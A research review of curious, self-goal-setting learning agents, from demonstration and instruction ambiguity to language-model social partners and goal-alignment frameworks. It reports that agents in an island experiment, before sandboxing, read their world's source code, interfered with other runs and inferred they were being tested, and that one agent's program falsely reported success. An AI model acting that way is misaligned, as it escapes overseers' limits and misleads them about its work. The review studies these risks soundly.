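Caselles-Dupré and colleagues compared two teachers. The naive teacher had learned only to reach every goal. The pedagogical teacher had also received an extra reward during training whenever it could identify its own goal from its own successful movements. In one example, the red and green blocks start together and the blue one is further away. The naive teacher moved blue next to red for both "blue close to red" and "all three close together". The pedagogical teacher moved red over to blue for the first goal and brought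 blue to the other two blocks for the second. Across 500 situations drawn from a hand-made list of ambiguous cases, the naive teacher's demonstrations for two different goals ended in the same result 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the pedagogical teacher.

There were also two learners. The literal learner inferred goals with whatever policy it had. The pragmatic learner received the same kind of extra reward as the pedagogical teacher, which made its movements for different goals easier to tell apart. The next table shows how often the learner in each teacher-learner pair inferred the teacher's goal correctly, and how often it reached a goal when tested.

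| Teacher and learner | Goal inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goal reached, 100 per goal | Goal inferred, 1,000 per goal | Goal reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

When demonstrations were scarce, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. This is encouraging for ordinary users, because improving a robot is easier than training everyone who might teach it. But even the scarce condition used 3,500 demonstrations across the 35 goals, which would take a person nearly ten hours at ten seconds each. With only 10 demonstrations per goal, no teacher-learner pair mastered all the goals. Even after 35,000 demonstrations, the best learner misread the goal of about one in seven.

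These learners are also not "pragmatic" in the roadmap's sense, which requires a learner to reason about why the teacher chose one example over another, as in the last row of the stacking table. Here, the learner and teacher have no model of each other. Each has only learned to move in ways that reveal its goal, which makes their habits easier to match. No one has tested whether this would help a robot infer the goals of a person, whose body and habits differ from its own.

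*GRAIL* (2026) addresses that problem by learning how demonstrators behave when they pursue each candidate goal, using a set of demonstrations for each one rather than the learner's own policy. The idea is that even noisy or consistently biased behaviour has a recognisable pattern. This would suit a teacher who always approaches the blocks in the same roundabout way. However, the method needs a finite list of goals and examples of each, which nobody can supply for goals the agent has yet to invent.

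Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' Bayesian method has the same limit, since it calculates a probability for every goal on the list. They also tried a neural network that predicted the goal directly from a demonstration. With 100 pedagogical demonstrations per goal, the network was 46 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the Bayesian method, though the gap had nearly closed by 1,000. They point out that such a network could work with infinitely many goals, where the Bayesian method would be difficult to apply.

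### Instructions that fit more than one goal

Words can be as ambiguous as movements. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani gave two artificial agents a plain red block, a plain blue one and a striped blue one. Each of the three possible goals was to put a particular pair of blocks close together. The teacher could mention only one feature of each block. Of the 14 possible instructions, six fit more than one goal. For example, "Put red next to blue" could refer to either blue block.

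The naive teacher chose at random among the instructions that fit its goal so, going by the published list, about 63 per cent of its instructions were ambiguous. The pedagogical teacher used only the eight instructions that each fit only one goal. For the red block and the striped one, it would say "put red next to striped".

To check its understanding before acting, the learner inferred a goal from the teacher's instruction and restated it with another instruction. The teacher then inferred a goal from the restatement. If this goal matched the one the teacher had meant, the learner pursued the goal it had inferred; otherwise, the teacher tried a new instruction. After each rejection, a pragmatic learner reduced the probability it gave to that restatement for that goal by 0.1 and rescaled the rest, while a literal learner changed nothing.

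Literal learners kept making communication errors at a constant rate, while pragmatic learners made fewer over time. With a pedagogical teacher and a pragmatic learner, the errors eventually stopped. Pragmatic learners also adapted to teachers who tended to mention either colour or texture, and then did nearly as well as with the pedagogical teacher. Literal learners couldn't benefit from these habits. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but because it used only three goals, it provides little evidence of how well the mechanism would handle ordinary speech.

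### Mixing demonstrations with self-chosen practice

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' learners trained on goals that a teacher had chosen. Nguyen and Oudeyer's socially guided intrinsic motivation lets a robot choose most of its own goals, guided by occasional demonstrations.

In their experiment, a simulated arm with six joints held a fishing rod and had to learn to place the float anywhere on the water. Each movement had 25 adjustable parameters. The robot chose target points by learning progress, as in the designs described above, but after every 30 movements it received a demonstration. It briefly copied the demonstrated movement with small variations, then added the place where the float had landed to its possible goals and went back to choosing its own targets.

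This robot's teacher was a real person, though one of the researchers, who recorded 127 demonstrations by guiding a physical arm by hand while the simulated one followed. Nguyen and Oudeyer compared several ways of learning over 5,000 movements. The robot that combined demonstrations with its own goals was the most accurate, with about half the error of a robot that moved at random. Robots that only chose their own goals or only copied demonstrations did about equally well, and both beat random movement. A robot that just watched the teacher, without practising, did worst.

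The person's demonstrations worked slightly better than carefully selected ones from robots that had already learned the task, even though the person's movements were harder for the learner to reproduce. Those movements all had a similar, regular shape, which Nguyen and Oudeyer think made them easier to generalize from.

The demonstrations also changed which goals the robot set. In one test, the space of possible targets was 10,000 times its normal size, so the float could reach only a tiny part of it. The robot scattered its goals over the whole space when it had no teacher, but concentrated them around the reachable part when it had one. A few examples thus guided the robot strongly without restricting its goals, because one of its three rules for choosing goals draws at random from the whole space.

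The robot treats wherever the float lands as a possible goal, without inferring where the teacher meant it to land. The teacher was aiming at points on a grid but had no experience of fishing, so the robot added near misses to its possible goals along with the hits. That doesn't matter when the robot is supposed to reach every point on the water. But in a kitchen, a robot with the same rule would add "cup on the floor" to its goals after watching someone drop a cup.

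Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, let a learner decide when to ask for help, whom to ask and whether to mimic or emulate the answer. The learner, a simulated arm, learned to throw a ball to different distances and heights and to place it at different angles. It had three simulated teachers, one for throwing and two for placing. It misread the movements of one placing teacher, reversing two of the acceleration values.

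The robot rated each combination of learning method and type of result by

interest = average recent progress / cost

with a cost of 2 for asking a teacher and 1 for practising alone. Asking therefore had to produce twice as much progress to be equally attractive. Over 8,000 movements, the robot rarely mimicked the teacher whose movements it misread. But it emulated that teacher about as often as the other placing teacher, because it understood where the ball had ended up. It also practised alone more and more as it learned.

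Emulation thus protected the robot from misreading the teacher's movements, but learning progress wouldn't have protected it from misreading the teacher's goal. A robot can make excellent progress on a goal that its teacher never intended, and by this rule it would then ask for more demonstrations of that goal.

Few people outside the research teams have taught these robots. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, Nguyen's overview of the work up to 2024, mentions a study in which a learner asked a person for help recognising three-dimensional objects. It also reports that learners of this kind cope with a teacher who keeps repeating the same few demonstrations, because they can also learn in other ways. In 2013, Nguyen and Oudeyer were still planning to study how non-experts' demonstrations affect learning.

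### What happens after a misreading

A robot that misreads a demonstration may add the wrong goal to its repertoire and keep practising it after the teacher has left, even if the teacher said the guess was wrong. In the block experiments, the teacher always told the learner whether it had inferred the right goal. After a wrong guess, the learner left the demonstration out of its training data but still practised the goal it had guessed. This was harmless because all 35 goals were acceptable. Where some goals are not acceptable, the learner should also remove a rejected guess from its goal space, or at least not practise it in the next episode.

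Asking before acting is safer, but a badly chosen question can confirm a misunderstanding. Suppose the teacher in the instruction experiment wants the red block next to the plain blue one and says "put red next to blue". The learner takes "blue" to mean the striped block and replies "put blue next to red". This fits what the teacher wants, so the teacher may accept it. The learner will then practise the wrong goal, and it won't correct its interpretation because it does that only after a rejection. Asking "put striped next to red" would have exposed the misunderstanding.

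Acting out a guess has the same weakness. If the robot responds to the stacking demonstration by putting red on blue, the teacher will be satisfied whether she wanted that stack or any stack. Putting green on red would be more informative, because only a teacher who wanted any stack would approve. But an informative action can also cause harm. A robot that is unsure whether it may throw anything or only the ball could find out by throwing a glass. For goals like these, it has to ask in words or test its guess in a simulation the teacher can watch.

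The robot could also look for a situation in which the teacher's next action will reveal the intended goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls such situations critical decision points. The robot keeps a probability for each goal a person might have, and calculates which states would make people with different goals act most differently. With the blocks, it could take the red one away and ask the teacher to demonstrate again. Someone who wants any stack will put green on blue or blue on green, while someone who wants red on blue will ask for the red block back.

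A robot can also infer the goal more accurately by watching for longer before it acts. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that guesses which goal a user is steering towards and helps them reach it. On 194 recorded cursor paths, it identified the goal correctly 75 per cent of the time after a quarter of the path, 91 per cent after half and 99 per cent after three quarters. However, watching for longer helps only if the rest of the movement distinguishes the possible goals. Someone stacking a red object on a blue one makes the same movement from start to finish whether or not the colours matter.

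None of these remedies works if the robot's list of candidate goals doesn't include the teacher's. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates, even if they are all wrong. Suppose the teacher put red on blue only to make room for a plate. The robot still gives "red on blue" a probability of 6/7, rising to 97 per cent after a second identical demonstration. If it then asks whether she wants red on blue or any stack, she has to be able to answer "neither", and the robot has to be able to learn a goal it hadn't considered.

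## Language models in the role of the social partner

Autotelic agents may practise for tens of thousands of episodes, and few people have time to act as the social partner throughout. Researchers mostly used scripts instead, but a script can only describe or judge outcomes that its programmers listed, so it is poorly suited to an agent that is meant to reach outcomes they didn't anticipate. A language model can comment on almost anything that can be put into words, for a few cents an episode, so several teams have used one as the social partner since 2022.

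### Internalising the partner

In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) base their case for using language models as social partners on Vygotsky's account of how children learn to guide themselves. A parent might tell a child doing a jigsaw to "look for the corners first". Later the child says this aloud while working alone, and later still she only thinks it. She has internalised the parent's help, meaning she has built a model of the parent and can now produce the help herself.

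Colas and colleagues want agents to learn from the language they hear, as when an agent that is repeatedly told to grasp red objects begins to pay attention to colour. They also want agents to learn to produce the partner's side of the conversation, for example by describing what they have just done, breaking a task into steps or proposing a goal. IMAGINE does this on a small scale by learning to judge its own success and inventing goals from the partner's words. But an agent with a single partner can internalise only what that partner talks about.

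Large language models train on an enormous amount of human writing. Colas and colleagues propose using them as ready-made, though imperfect, models of a culture, including its values, customs and interests. An agent consulting such a model would have some idea of what people do in kitchens before it entered one.

Colas and colleagues also warn that language models can pass on false information and harmful biases, which an agent might then act on. Even accurate cultural knowledge narrows an agent's search. Knowing that knives are usually in kitchens saves time, but long cultural support for an earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of the sun-centred one. They want agents to test what they learn from their cultural models and to edit those models based on experience.

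Experiments can correct factual errors but are much less useful for correcting values. A robot can open drawers to find out where the knives are. If it drops a vase, it learns that vases break, but not whether the owner minds. Someone would have to decide which parts of the cultural model the agent may rewrite, and the proposal leaves that open.

### LMA3 gives one model three jobs

In 2023, Colas and colleagues built LMA3, short for "language model augmented autotelic agent". It acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with a few tools and seven ingredients. The agent reads descriptions of the kitchen and types commands to open containers, pick things up, and cut or cook ingredients. Each episode lasts 25 commands and starts from the same state.

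An episode runs as follows.

1. The goal generator reads a log of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has reached. It writes a new goal and breaks it into two to four goals from the list. For example, it split "rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard" into picking up each item and putting it in the cupboard.
2. The agent replays the commands it has stored for those smaller goals, sometimes cutting the last one short. It then types random commands, favouring ones it has rarely used.
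3. The relabeler reads the log and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, whether or not it was pursuing them, and the step at which it achieved each one.
4. The reward function reads the log and decides whether the agent achieved the main goal, the smaller goals and each goal on the relabeler's list.
5. The agent stores the commands that led to each achieved goal. If it already has a sequence for that goal, it keeps the shorter one.

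The goal generator, relabeler and reward function are all the same model, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, with different prompts. For the first 4,000 episodes, the goal generator is off, and the agent picks at random from the goals the relabeler has found. This lets the agent collect simple goals before it starts combining them.

The agent's policy is only a table of stored commands, so it would fail if someone rearranged the kitchen. Colas and colleagues accepted this because they were studying goals rather than skills, and a simple learner needs fewer calls to the model. A run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240. A person doing the same work at one minute per log would need 167 hours. A neural policy that could handle changes would need about a million episodes, which the team estimated would cost around $22,400 at 2023 prices.

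In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 produced about 9,000 differently worded goals, none written by an engineer. Many overlap, since "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two. To test whether the agents had learned anything people might want, the researchers wrote a separate list of 69 goals, such as frying a potato or opening the fridge. They then searched the agents' stored commands with an error-free program and found sequences that achieved 98 per cent of the list. Before this search, the agents did less well because the relabeler had sometimes described other things they had done in the same episodes. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the list is a modest test, because it mostly pairs each basic action with each object.

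### How eleven examples changed the agent's goals

People influenced LMA3's goals through the relabeler's prompt, which contained two sample logs and eleven descriptions of what happened in them. In the plain version, the descriptions were simple, such as "roast a white onion". The researchers then rewrote all eleven for the same two logs, with descriptions such as "use the oven for the second time" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it", and called these examples human advice.

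Agents with the advice discovered a wider range of goals than agents without it, and the difference lasted. More of their goals combined or repeated actions, and slightly more used general words like "ingredient" instead of naming an object. The advice changed what the agents set out to do, but it made no real difference to how many of the 69 basic goals they could achieve (98 per cent with it and 99 per cent without).

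A person wrote eleven phrases once, and they affected every later episode, which is a strong influence for so little effort. An owner who wanted a robot to practise tidying could presumably fill the examples with tidying goals, although the experiment tested advice about the form of goals rather than their subject.

The advice is only a soft preference, because the relabeler can still describe anything else that happens. LMA3 agents adopted goals such as "waste food" and "pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher". The relabeler is prompted to pick the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" in the log. An odd outcome may meet that standard better than a useful one, and the loop has no step for checking whether anyone would want the result.

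Most of the diversity in goals came from describing what had happened rather than from inventing goals. Switching on the goal generator increased diversity only slightly, and nearly all of its more complex goals were recipes. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the kitchen environment, which offers little else to do. Diversity fell sharply when they stopped asking the model to reason step by step before it answered.

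### When a model judges success

The researchers tested the reward function's reliability by comparing its labels with people's on 100 episodes. It missed 9 per cent of real successes and counted 9 per cent of failures as successes.

The practical effect of those figures depends on how often the agent really succeeds. If it achieves a hard goal in 5 per cent of 1,000 attempts, it has 50 successes and 950 failures. The reward function would recognise about 45 of the successes and wrongly accept about 86 of the failures, so roughly two thirds of the successes it reported would be false. The table extends this calculation and adds a better judge with an error rate of only 1 per cent for each kind of error.

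| How often the agent really succeeds | False share of reported successes, 9% errors | False share of reported successes, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of attempts | 9% | 1% |
| 20% | 28% | 4% |
| 5% | 65% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |

So a judge is least reliable on the goals an agent has barely begun to master, which are the ones most worth practising. The calculation uses the same error rates for every goal, but a real model probably makes more mistakes on vague goals like "tidy up" than on "open the fridge".

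False successes are more damaging because LMA3 keeps the shortest sequence for each goal. Suppose the agent has learned to fry a potato in eight commands, and the reward function then wrongly accepts a five-command attempt that leaves it raw. The agent would replace the working sequence with the failed one, and its records would still show the goal as mastered. Colas and colleagues also used this reward function to measure how well the agents had mastered the goals they discovered, so those success rates include its mistakes.

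The reward function also checks the relabeler, which might describe things that never happened. This check works better when the two make different mistakes. If 10 of every 100 descriptions are wrong and the reward function's errors are independent of the relabeler's, only about 1 per cent of the descriptions it accepts will be wrong. If it repeats the relabeler's mistake in half of those 10 cases, the figure rises to 6 per cent. LMA3 uses the same model for both jobs, so some shared mistakes are likely, but the experiment didn't measure them.

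### Asking a model what is interesting

An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress can stay busy with trivial ones, because there is always another small variation to master. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. The researchers asked a language model to predict which tasks people would find worth learning next, given what the agent could already do. The agent still chose tasks by learning progress, but OMNI multiplied the weight of every task the model classified as boring by 0.001.

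They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting wood several times, and 1,023 that they treated as impossible. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least a fifth of the time. The table gives median results from ten runs. The last column is the difference between the two medians and is approximate.

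| How the agent chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Repetitive tasks learned, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | about 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | about 46 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 | about 68 |

OMNI did almost as well as an agent that received perfect information about which tasks were interesting by the researchers' own definition. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, it learned eight tasks, compared with four for an agent guided by learning progress alone. The experiments show that the language model could apply the researchers' distinction between new and repetitive tasks, which is easier than predicting what a particular person would care about.

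The last column suggests that discouraging certain goals may not limit an agent's abilities. Agents that were steered away from repetitive tasks learned more of them, probably because an agent that collects wood well can do it five times in a row. IMAGINE agents similarly learned to achieve goals that a filter had stopped them from imagining.

The multiplier also can't guarantee that a discouraged goal stays rare, because OMNI rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If all 105 achievable tasks started with equal weights, the agent would choose boring ones 0.6 per cent of the time. If the weights of the interesting tasks also dropped to a thousandth, because the agent had stopped improving on them, it would choose boring ones 86 per cent of the time. Nothing this extreme seems to have happened, since Zhang and colleagues report that their agents did concentrate on interesting tasks.

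In another experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. This agent learned more tasks than agents that received random ones. In one published example, however, the code did not fully check the task, which was "Slice the potato with the knife." It checked that the potato was visible, then that the knife was visible, and finally that the potato was sliced, but not that the knife was used to slice it. In an example from the control condition, where GPT-4 had to turn code into sentences, it turned a check for a knife in a pot into an instruction to "put a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave".

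In both cases, a person who read only the sentences would have approved the wrong thing. Anyone checking an agent's goals therefore also has to read the code or run it on a few scenes where the right answer is obvious.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) added a further check by a model. After a model writes a new task and the code for its environment, another query asks a model to compare the task with the most similar ones in an archive and judge whether it is interestingly new. The reasoning is that evaluating an idea is often easier for a model than coming up with a good one. The criteria include whether the task is novel, surprising and worthwhile. A dangerous task could easily be novel and surprising, and the model has to decide who the task should be worthwhile for.

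### An agent that forgets what people tell it

In these systems, a language model advises a separate learner. More recent agents are themselves language models that can write their own goals and act on them. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes one from October 2025, built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It could read and write files in the folder that contained its own code. At the start of each run, a user could give it a request, which it could adopt, modify or replace with its own task. At the end, it chose what to save to a file as memory.

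The agent's choice of tasks depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It explored the folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. Left alone for several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that tested for square numbers. These standard programming exercises are common in the text such models train on. Cultural knowledge had narrowed the search, much like the risk described in the 2022 proposal.

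Memory mattered just as much. If the agent didn't record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same task again. It chose the most varied tasks when prompted to record each task along with its actions and their results.

People could steer the agent by asking for more novel tasks, and it adjusted its choices sensibly in the next run. But it didn't save their feedback, so the effect soon disappeared. GANGSTR, by contrast, kept rehearsing a partner's suggestions after the partner had gone. An obvious remedy is for the software around the agent to save feedback automatically, rather than leaving that choice to the agent. The study reports only qualitative observations of one small model, and larger models may manage their memories better.

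### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, a team at MIT ran a much stronger model for much longer. They placed 13 agents, all called Eko, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. Eko is a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7. It observes the island as a list of objects and positions, and it can walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island has hills and platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It has no score, and no person gave the agents a task.

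The researchers reset the island and the conversation every hour, keeping only the agent's own files, which included a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

The agents built towers, climbed, arranged cubes into pictures and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also ran experiments, and several discovered that the rock produces new cubes when it hits something hard enough. The agents all started from the same state, but their histories diverged. One drew a different figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours in a row.

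One agent misjudged its own success and later corrected the mistake. It wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported ten perfect rounds. The agent recorded the achievement in its memory and built a monument to it. Later it tried 50 rounds, and the program reported 50 successes in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so the agent realised that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and started again with a stricter rule. The first ten rounds had contained the same error, which the agent noticed only because the 50 rounds were impossibly fast.

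### What the agents learned

The researchers then gave each experienced agent four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 fresh agents. The highest point on the island is called the Spire.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
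| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | similar overall, and all built higher than 4 blocks |

The experienced agents clearly benefited from their undirected activity on the island, compared with agents that had none. But no group spent 30 hours on assigned tasks or on a systematic survey of the island, so the experiment doesn't show whether undirected activity is a better way to learn than instruction.

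The model's weights never changed, so whatever the agents had learned was in their files. To confirm this, the researchers erased every mention of one technique or belief from each of three agents' files, then ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each task.

- One agent lost its notes on making cubes with the rock. It went from six towers to two on average, while its results on the other tasks stayed about the same.
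- Another had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better, which was false. It built taller towers once the researchers had erased this belief.
- A third lost its notes on throwing in mid-jump. It took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire, but it put more objects there when it was free to climb, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

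Anyone who can edit text can therefore read such an agent's notes to see what it has recorded as true, then change what it can do. Both are much harder with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. But an agent may relearn a deleted skill. One of the fresh agents found the rock trick during its one-hour test and used it to build five towers.

The edits changed how well agents did on tasks that the researchers had set. The experiment didn't test whether editing an agent's memory changes the goals it sets for itself, though one agent's history suggests that it might. Early on, this agent decided that jumping was useless, labelled the conclusion "verified" and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a platform and spent most of its time drawing on the ground. This false conclusion seems to have kept it from pursuing goals that involved jumping or climbing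 for 30 hours, although it may simply have preferred drawing.

By the same logic, a person could write "leave the ring where it is" in the file and expect the agent to respect it. The agent may not do so for long, because it is supposed to revise this file and may decide the sentence is out of date. The researchers used stronger measures to keep the agents on the island. In early runs without a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), agents read the source code of their world or began to interfere with other runs. Some worked out that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing. The researchers then cut each agent off from everything except its own island and files.

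### How much came from the prompt

The agents had some direction from a file called SOUL.md, which described them as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring. To see how much this mattered, the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities.

This suggests that the word "curious" didn't cause the agents' behaviour, but other prompting could have. Those five agents still had the knowledge file template, which prompts them to record hypotheses, rate the evidence for them and note what would refute them. An agent that fills it in will probably do something that looks like an experiment. With only five runs and a fixed list of activities, the comparison could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

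Changing the model made a more obvious difference. Five agents based on GPT-5.5 and five based on Kimi K2.6 had the full persona file but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and these agents spent more of their time resting or editing files. Each model ran in a different coding assistant, so the model may not explain the whole difference. Still, the choice of model may influence an agent's goals more than anything its owner writes in the prompt, though few owners would think of that choice as setting goals.

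The researchers define play by four features of behaviour: self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agent pursues for their own sake and readily changes. They had another language model score the transcripts for these features. They claim only that the behaviour fits the definition, and leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything. Digital Trends, a technology news site, made the same distinction when it reported the results.

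The agents could have earned these scores without playing. Human writing is full of basketball, bowling and stargazing, so a model trained on it could produce convincing accounts of play by imitating it. The researchers reply that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the agents learned new and useful facts about an unfamiliar world. That is good evidence of learning, but an agent can learn about a world without playing in it. A judge trained on similar text is also likely to classify the same familiar activities as play.

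The answer hardly matters to people who want to influence such agents. The agents chose goals, pursued them for hours and learned skills that nobody had asked for, including a throwing technique that the island's designers didn't know was possible.

### Whose judgement is it?

A language model is a much better source of goals than IMAGINE's rule for swapping words. It is likely to associate glasses with breaking, and it can apply that knowledge to a vase that nobody has mentioned. Colas and colleagues hoped to gain this ability from a cultural model, and no scripted partner offers it.

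But a language model captures what people generally write, not what a particular owner wants. Suppose the owner keeps her grandmother's chipped cup on a shelf and a box of old glasses by the door for recycling. A household robot that relied on general knowledge might protect the glasses and throw away the cup. A more capable model might still make this mistake, because its training text doesn't include which things she wants to keep, so somebody has to tell it. Colas and colleagues wrote in their 2022 proposal that agents with language models should ideally suit particular users' needs, but neither LMA3 nor OMNI included such a user.

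LMA3's reward function checks whether the agent achieved a goal, and OMNI's model checks whether a task is interesting. Neither checks whether an owner would accept the goal, so "waste food" could pass both tests. A designer could ask a model whether the owner would accept it, but the answer would still be a prediction of her approval. If the same model proposes the goals and makes this prediction, it may well make the same mistakes in both. A different model might catch more of them, though two models trained on much the same text may still share some mistakes.

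Most of the human decisions in LMA3 were in its prompts. The researchers wrote the eleven examples and the request for interesting and creative goals, and left the rest to the model. They arguably endorsed the prompts, but they hadn't seen the 9,000 goals that resulted.

People can learn something about such a list without reading all of it. At five seconds each, an owner could read 300 of the 9,000 goals, chosen at random, in 25 minutes. If she found nothing objectionable, she could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the goals were unacceptable to her. Her judgements would also show how well a model predicted her approval. But 1 per cent of 9,000 is 90 goals, and the agent could choose any of them in its next episode.

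## Stating limits on the goal space explicitly

Besides reading a sample of the goals a robot has already adopted, its owner could state beforehand what she wants from it and what she won't accept, and have it derive its goals from that statement. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) propose a framework for robots that work this way. They revised the paper in 2025, and by December had retitled it around the "autonomy-alignment problem", which is how to keep a robot's goals in line with what people want without losing the benefits of letting it choose them. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

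Baldassarre and colleagues start from the complaint that curious robots get hooked on anything that interests them. Such a robot might search a personal bag, break fragile objects while handling them or enter a forbidden room. The field's usual yardstick does nothing to discourage this. The robot explores freely, and researchers then test it on tasks drawn from everything that is possible in its environment. The best robot is the one whose adjustable parameters θ satisfy

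θ* = arg max E [ R(g) ], with g drawn from τ

where τ is the distribution of all possible goals and R(g) measures how well the robot performs on goal g. If it is possible to empty a handbag in the house, getting better at emptying handbags raises the score, just as getting better at laying the table does.

### From a purpose to a goal

A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. A desire is the robot's internal representation of that purpose. Neither is specific to one environment. In one house, the purpose may mean putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The robot therefore needs a way to turn its desire into a specific goal in each environment, which the framework calls a domain. A domain includes the robot's body as well as its surroundings,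 because robots with different arms can do different things in the same room.

The framework handles this in steps. The robot observes the state of the world, then summarises its observation as a point in a desire space, which records only what matters for that desire. For "some apples in a basket on the table", the space could have two dimensions, the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table. A utility function gives each point a value. The goal in a given kitchen is then the set of states

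G = { s : U(f(o(s))) ≠ 0 }

where o(s) is what the robot observes in state *s*, f turns that observation into a point in the desire space, and U is the utility of the point. In practice, the desire provides an achievement function that the robot can take from house to house.

This takes much less work than listing goals for every home, but the robot will also apply the desire to objects its owner never considered. Suppose the desire is that a container should hold one kind of fruit. In the kitchen where the owner taught the robot, the containers were bowls and baskets. The next kitchen has a fish tank, and filling it with apples satisfies the desire. Checking the robot's goals in the first house wouldn't have revealed this problem.

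### When the person and the robot mean the same thing

People and robots perceive the world with different sensors, so their internal representations of a goal can't be identical. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore compare the states of the world that these representations refer to. A person's purpose and a robot's desire are aligned if, in each domain, they correspond to the same set of states. They call this triangular alignment because the person and the robot are connected through the world rather than directly.

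Alignment can also be partial. Suppose the owner would accept ten arrangements of a kitchen as sorted fruit, and the robot's goal covers twelve arrangements, including eight of her ten. The robot then counts four arrangements as success that she hasn't endorsed, a third of its total, and fails to recognise two that she would accept.

Baldassarre and colleagues suggest developing metrics for this overlap but don't choose one, and the choice matters. One common metric divides the number of states both parties accept by the number that either accepts. The next table shows this metric for this robot and two others.

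| Robot | States its goal covers | Shared with the owner's ten | Overlap score | Share of its successes she hasn't endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot above | 12 | 8 | 57% | 33% |
| A cautious robot | 4 | 4 | 40% | 0% |
| A permissive robot | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

The cautious robot has the lowest overlap score, but it is the only one that never aims for something its owner hasn't accepted. The overlap score treats both kinds of mismatch alike, which is reasonable for measuring how useful a robot is, but only the last column measures whether the robot stays within endorsed bounds.

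Even that column is calculated as if the robot were equally likely to end up in any of the states its goal covers. DECSTR tended to choose the easiest arrangement that satisfied its goal. If each of the four unendorsed arrangements is three times as easy to reach as each of the eight endorsed ones, and the robot reaches them in that proportion, 60 per cent of its successes will be unendorsed. The count also gives a lime among the lemons the same weight as a broken bowl. Baldassarre and colleagues propose weighting states by their utility, which would help account for the harm of a broken bowl, provided that somebody has given that state a negative value.

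An owner can't list every acceptable state of her kitchen, but she can judge examples. If the robot showed her five of its twelve success states at random, she would have a 7 per cent chance of finding all five acceptable, so she would probably discover the mismatch in under a minute. However, she would be judging pictures, and a picture of neatly sorted fruit may not show the vase on the floor.

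### Needs and missions

The framework distinguishes desires by where they come from. A need is a desire that the designer hardwires, such as keeping the battery charged or collecting images of fruit to train a classifier. Even an obstacle-avoidance reflex counts as a need if learning can't modify it. A mission is a desire that the robot learns during its working life, normally to match a user's purpose.

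Needs seem the obvious place to put limits, and Baldassarre and colleagues give ethical constraints as one of their main uses. A robot can't unlearn a need or misread it in a demonstration, and a malicious user can't persuade the robot to drop it. But the designer has to specify each need before knowing where the robot will work. "Do not break things" works as a need only if the robot can recognise breakage in any home, including in objects that didn't exist when it left the factory. The designer also can't know which things a particular owner treasures.

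Personal limits like these therefore have to be missions, so they are vulnerable to the problems of teaching. In an example scenario in the paper, the mission starts out empty, and the user can say "Robot: well done!" when the robot has done what she wanted. A robot can learn what to pursue from this kind of praise, or from descriptions like those IMAGINE received, but not what to avoid.

A designer could combine the advantages of both by hardwiring a general need to respect whatever the owner has marked as off limits and letting the robot learn which things she has marked. The framework allows this, because learning a mission always relies on some hardwired criterion. The robot couldn't learn to disregard the marks, though it might still fail to detect one.

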